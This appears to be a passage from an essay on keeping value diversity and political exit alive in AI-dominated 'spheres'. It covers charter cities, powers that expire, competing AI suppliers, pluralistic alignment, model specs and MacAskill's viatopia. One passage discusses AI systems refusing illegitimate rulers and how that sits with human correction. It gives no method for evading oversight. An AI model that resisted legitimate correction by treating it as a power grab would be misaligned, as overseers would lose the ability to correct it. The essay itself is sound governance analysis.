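The anarchist writer Kevin Carson objects to exit without a vote. Some things, such as a workplace or a local power grid, need one policy for everybody who uses them. Carson argues in *Exit and Voice* that if those people have no say, the owner decides and they can only obey or leave, so they are free only to choose which owner to obey. He wants people to be able to leave and also to make decisions democratically. An essay published by C4SS, a left-libertarian group, adds that the freedom to found your own state benefits those who can afford it.

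Both writers attack plans for small private states, but their objections apply at least as well to AI spheres. If there were two spheres and neither held elections, Ruth could at most choose between their rulers. A vote would not help her much either if 95% of her compatriots shared the official outlook. Elections would still help remove rulers who failed by the sphere's own standards, and the threat of departure might not do that once AI systems had replaced most workers. Farrell credits Buterin with the more modest view that exit should limit central power, not replace it.

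### Room to found new communities

In 2023 Buterin brought about 200 people to Montenegro to live for two months in a "popup city" called Zuzalu. Many similar gatherings followed, but he noticed that they tended to get shorter, smaller and more generic until they resembled conferences. They often dropped their experiments in government and attempts to win legal autonomy. He concludes that a culture needs a permanent place, because a group that cares about health, for example, needs its own restaurants and daily routines. The place can be as small as Longyearbyen, in the Norwegian Arctic, which has 2,600 people and supports a school, a hospital, an airport and about ten restaurants. But Próspera, a semi-autonomous zone in Honduras, had around 100 residents when he visited, and he found one restaurant within walking distance.

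States very rarely give up sovereignty over land, so Buterin expects them to host zones with some laws of their own. The host gains investment and skilled people, and Próspera also pays its host 12% of the tax revenue it collects. An AI power could host such zones too, and supply computing along with the land. If 1% of a sphere of four billion people lived in new towns of 10,000, there would be 4,000 towns. Even if every town had a different value system, the sphere's effective number of value systems would hardly rise above 1 if everyone else shared a single one. But the towns would add 4,000 candidates for Nozick's filter, and people like Ruth could move to one without crossing a hostile border.

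The host government can always change its mind about a zone. Honduras repealed the law behind Próspera in 2022, and its Supreme Court later ruled such zones unconstitutional. Próspera's backers responded with an international arbitration claim for nearly $11 billion. A claim that large is a serious threat to Honduras, but an AI power could ignore it. Buterin suggests that hosts should be able to adjust a zone's privileges moderately but not cancel them overnight, which again requires courts that the government obeys. He does not expect most people to live in zones. The zones' main protection might be that they are too small to frighten anyone, although a nervous government could still feel threatened by 4,000 of them.

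### Powers that expire

A sphere could also put an end date on its most dangerous powers, such as border filters and automated policing, so that they lapse unless renewed. Britain does this with its armed forces, whose legal basis expires unless Parliament passes a new act every five years. No government can therefore keep an army for long without Parliament's approval, though Parliament has always given it.

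How much a renewal requirement achieves depends on the chance that each renewal fails. If that chance is 10%, a power has a 65% chance of lapsing at least once in ten renewals. If all the voters have learned from the same AI tutor and the chance of each renewal failing is 0.1%, the power's chance of lapsing falls to 1%. Renewal would be a better test if people who gained nothing from the power, such as citizens chosen by lot, made the decision after hearing from the power's critics.

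A government can ignore an expiry date set in law. Engineers could make this harder by building the date into the policing systems, so that the systems shut down on that date unless several independent bodies sign a new authorisation. Rulers who controlled the engineers could still have this shutdown removed, but they would have to do it openly or persuade many people to keep quiet.

The documents that tell AI systems how to behave need revision too. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that it is far too early for Anthropic to make its document hard to amend, since circumstances and public debate will change quickly. But making a document easy to correct also makes it easy for the next chief executive or government to corrupt.

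### Several AI suppliers in each sphere

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. A sphere could protect competition by breaking up monopolies, letting people take their records from one AI adviser to another, and requiring schools and courts to use several suppliers. Its own competition authority would enforce these measures, so their effectiveness would depend on its independence. Open-weight models from abroad would add some protection that no domestic regulator could take away.

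Competing suppliers do not guarantee different advice. Three American companies' models mostly used the same metaphor about time, and one government can impose the same rules on every firm. A regulator would need to check not only how many companies sell the systems but also how much the systems' answers differ on subjects such as marriage and ambition.

### AI systems built for many outlooks

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to make AI serve people with different values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions of it. Suppose a woman asks whether her widowed father should move in with her. The system could set out the range of reasonable views, answer from whichever outlook she asks for, or give each view as often as people hold it. If 70% of people would take him in and 30% would choose a care home, a system that always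 gave the majority's answer would have an effective number of 1 on this question, and one that answered in proportion would have 1.7. Proportional answers keep more variety in the population, but chance would decide which advice each person got. Setting out the range of views seems fairer to the woman.

OpenAI combines the first two versions. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) makes human agency one of five values for the company's models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, a model should approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a warning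 that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what a person really wants or what "future society should choose". The model may raise things the user has overlooked, but it should leave the decision to the user.

If models behaved this way, Ruth could ask for religious advice and get it. Her daughter, who has never thought of asking, would depend on the model to mention that other people live differently. The obstacle is the chain of command, in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users come last. A ministry that built a school tutor would be the developer, so it could tell the tutor to teach from the official perspective, using the same feature that lets a minority adapt a model. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

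*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's final authority on how its Claude models should behave, deals more directly with the balance of power. It instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that people who grab power have always needed the cooperation of many others, who can refuse, as a soldier can refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. If AI systems replace the soldiers, that check disappears unless the systems can refuse too. The January 2026 version also asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity.

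Letting an AI system refuse a ruler is the most useful of the AI-design remedies for a sphere, but a government could train its own model that never refused. Anthropic itself has some specialised models that do not fully fit its constitution. A system that may refuse a ruler also has to judge which rulers are legitimate, and people in China or Iran might not trust an American company's idea of legitimacy. Refusal is also hard to reconcile with letting humans correct the system, since a ruler could present an order to stop refusing as a correction.

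Wider consultation would help a little. For Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a chatbot or added their own. Consultation can improve a model's rules, but if a whole sphere uses one model, everyone in it is still subject to the same rules.

### Viatopia as a target

These remedies need a common aim. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes viatopia, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what career she wants but knows that a good education will keep her options open. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a perfect society in advance, which has gone badly, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance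 when many huge problems arrive together.

He also defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If we treat the best possible outcome as the best feasible one, the earlier model of independent uniform spheres needs four spheres to meet this threshold, and even then only if a quarter of all resources is enough to achieve nearly all possible value. If value is proportional to resources, no number of spheres meets the threshold.

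MacAskill's provisional list of conditions begins with things that help with almost any goal, such as abundance, technology, trade and safety from catastrophe. Two frozen spheres could have all of these. The second part of the list is more demanding: a wide variety of futures must remain possible, people must be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments must win out over time. The list doesn't include diversity as a separate item, but Ramsahoye quotes MacAskill as wanting many moral points of view to flourish. Diversity, reflection and open options depend on one another. Without diversity, people have few alternatives to reflect on. Diverse societies that don't reflect merely persist side by side, and people can't act on what they have learned unless their options remain open.

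Readers raised several objections in January 2026. David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should describe viatopia any better, and pointed out that the essay did not mention concentrated power or wealth. The example of the teenager partly answers his question, since it is often easier to identify a useful next step than a final goal. The omission is a real gap, because a dictator could provide most of the first part of the list.

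Wei Dai doubts that people are good enough at philosophy to reflect well, and pointed out that they also disagree about which arguments are better. He thinks the plan needs a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. That may be too much to require, but several groups could reflect by different methods and compare results. This would require variety within spheres, but not agreement on a method.

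Another reader, Simon, suggested that markets could serve as viatopia if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Toby Ord replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without somebody else losing, which could be true of a world with one very rich person and eight billion poor ones. Simon agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution. Tristan Katz thought the priority should be delaying superintelligence until it is safe. Delay would also give people time to set up safeguards while rulers still need their cooperation.

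### Locking in rules against lock-in

The last condition on MacAskill's list is that viatopia's structures should be hard for anyone to overturn. Ramsahoye likewise writes of a "designed cultural lock-in" that would admit good cultures and exclude bad ones. Preventing lock-in therefore seems to require locking in some rules. If a simple vote can abolish the right to leave, people could lose it for ever in one bad decade, but making it unchangeable would impose this generation's values on everyone after it.

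When Forethought published the essay in its newsletter, a reader proposed viatopia "all the way down", a society that never gives a final answer about how to live. The reader wasn't sure the idea was coherent. The idea also doesn't remove the paradox, since somebody would have to stop people from settling on an answer.

Some mistakes are much easier to undo than others. Later generations can repeal guarantees of exit, a free press and independent courts if they discover that these were a mistake, but if abolishing them was the mistake, nobody may be left who is able to say so. That is a reason to entrench only the rules that make correction possible, to leave out questions about religion, family or the purpose of life, and to keep even the entrenched rules open to slow amendment.

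However, a right to leave is not neutral towards a community that believes it must keep its members for the sake of their souls. Making such values very unlikely ever to prevail is a small step towards lock-in, as Finnveden and colleagues define it. Anyone who favours open spheres has to defend excluding these values on the merits, for instance by pointing to what closed spheres do to people like Ruth.

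Slow amendment could require two votes twenty years apart. Suppose a harmful change has a 5% chance of passing each vote and a good one has an 80% chance. If the votes are independent, the harmful change passes both 0.25% of the time and the good one 64%. But if one power's AI systems have taught and advised every voter throughout the twenty years, the second vote will mostly have the same result as the first.
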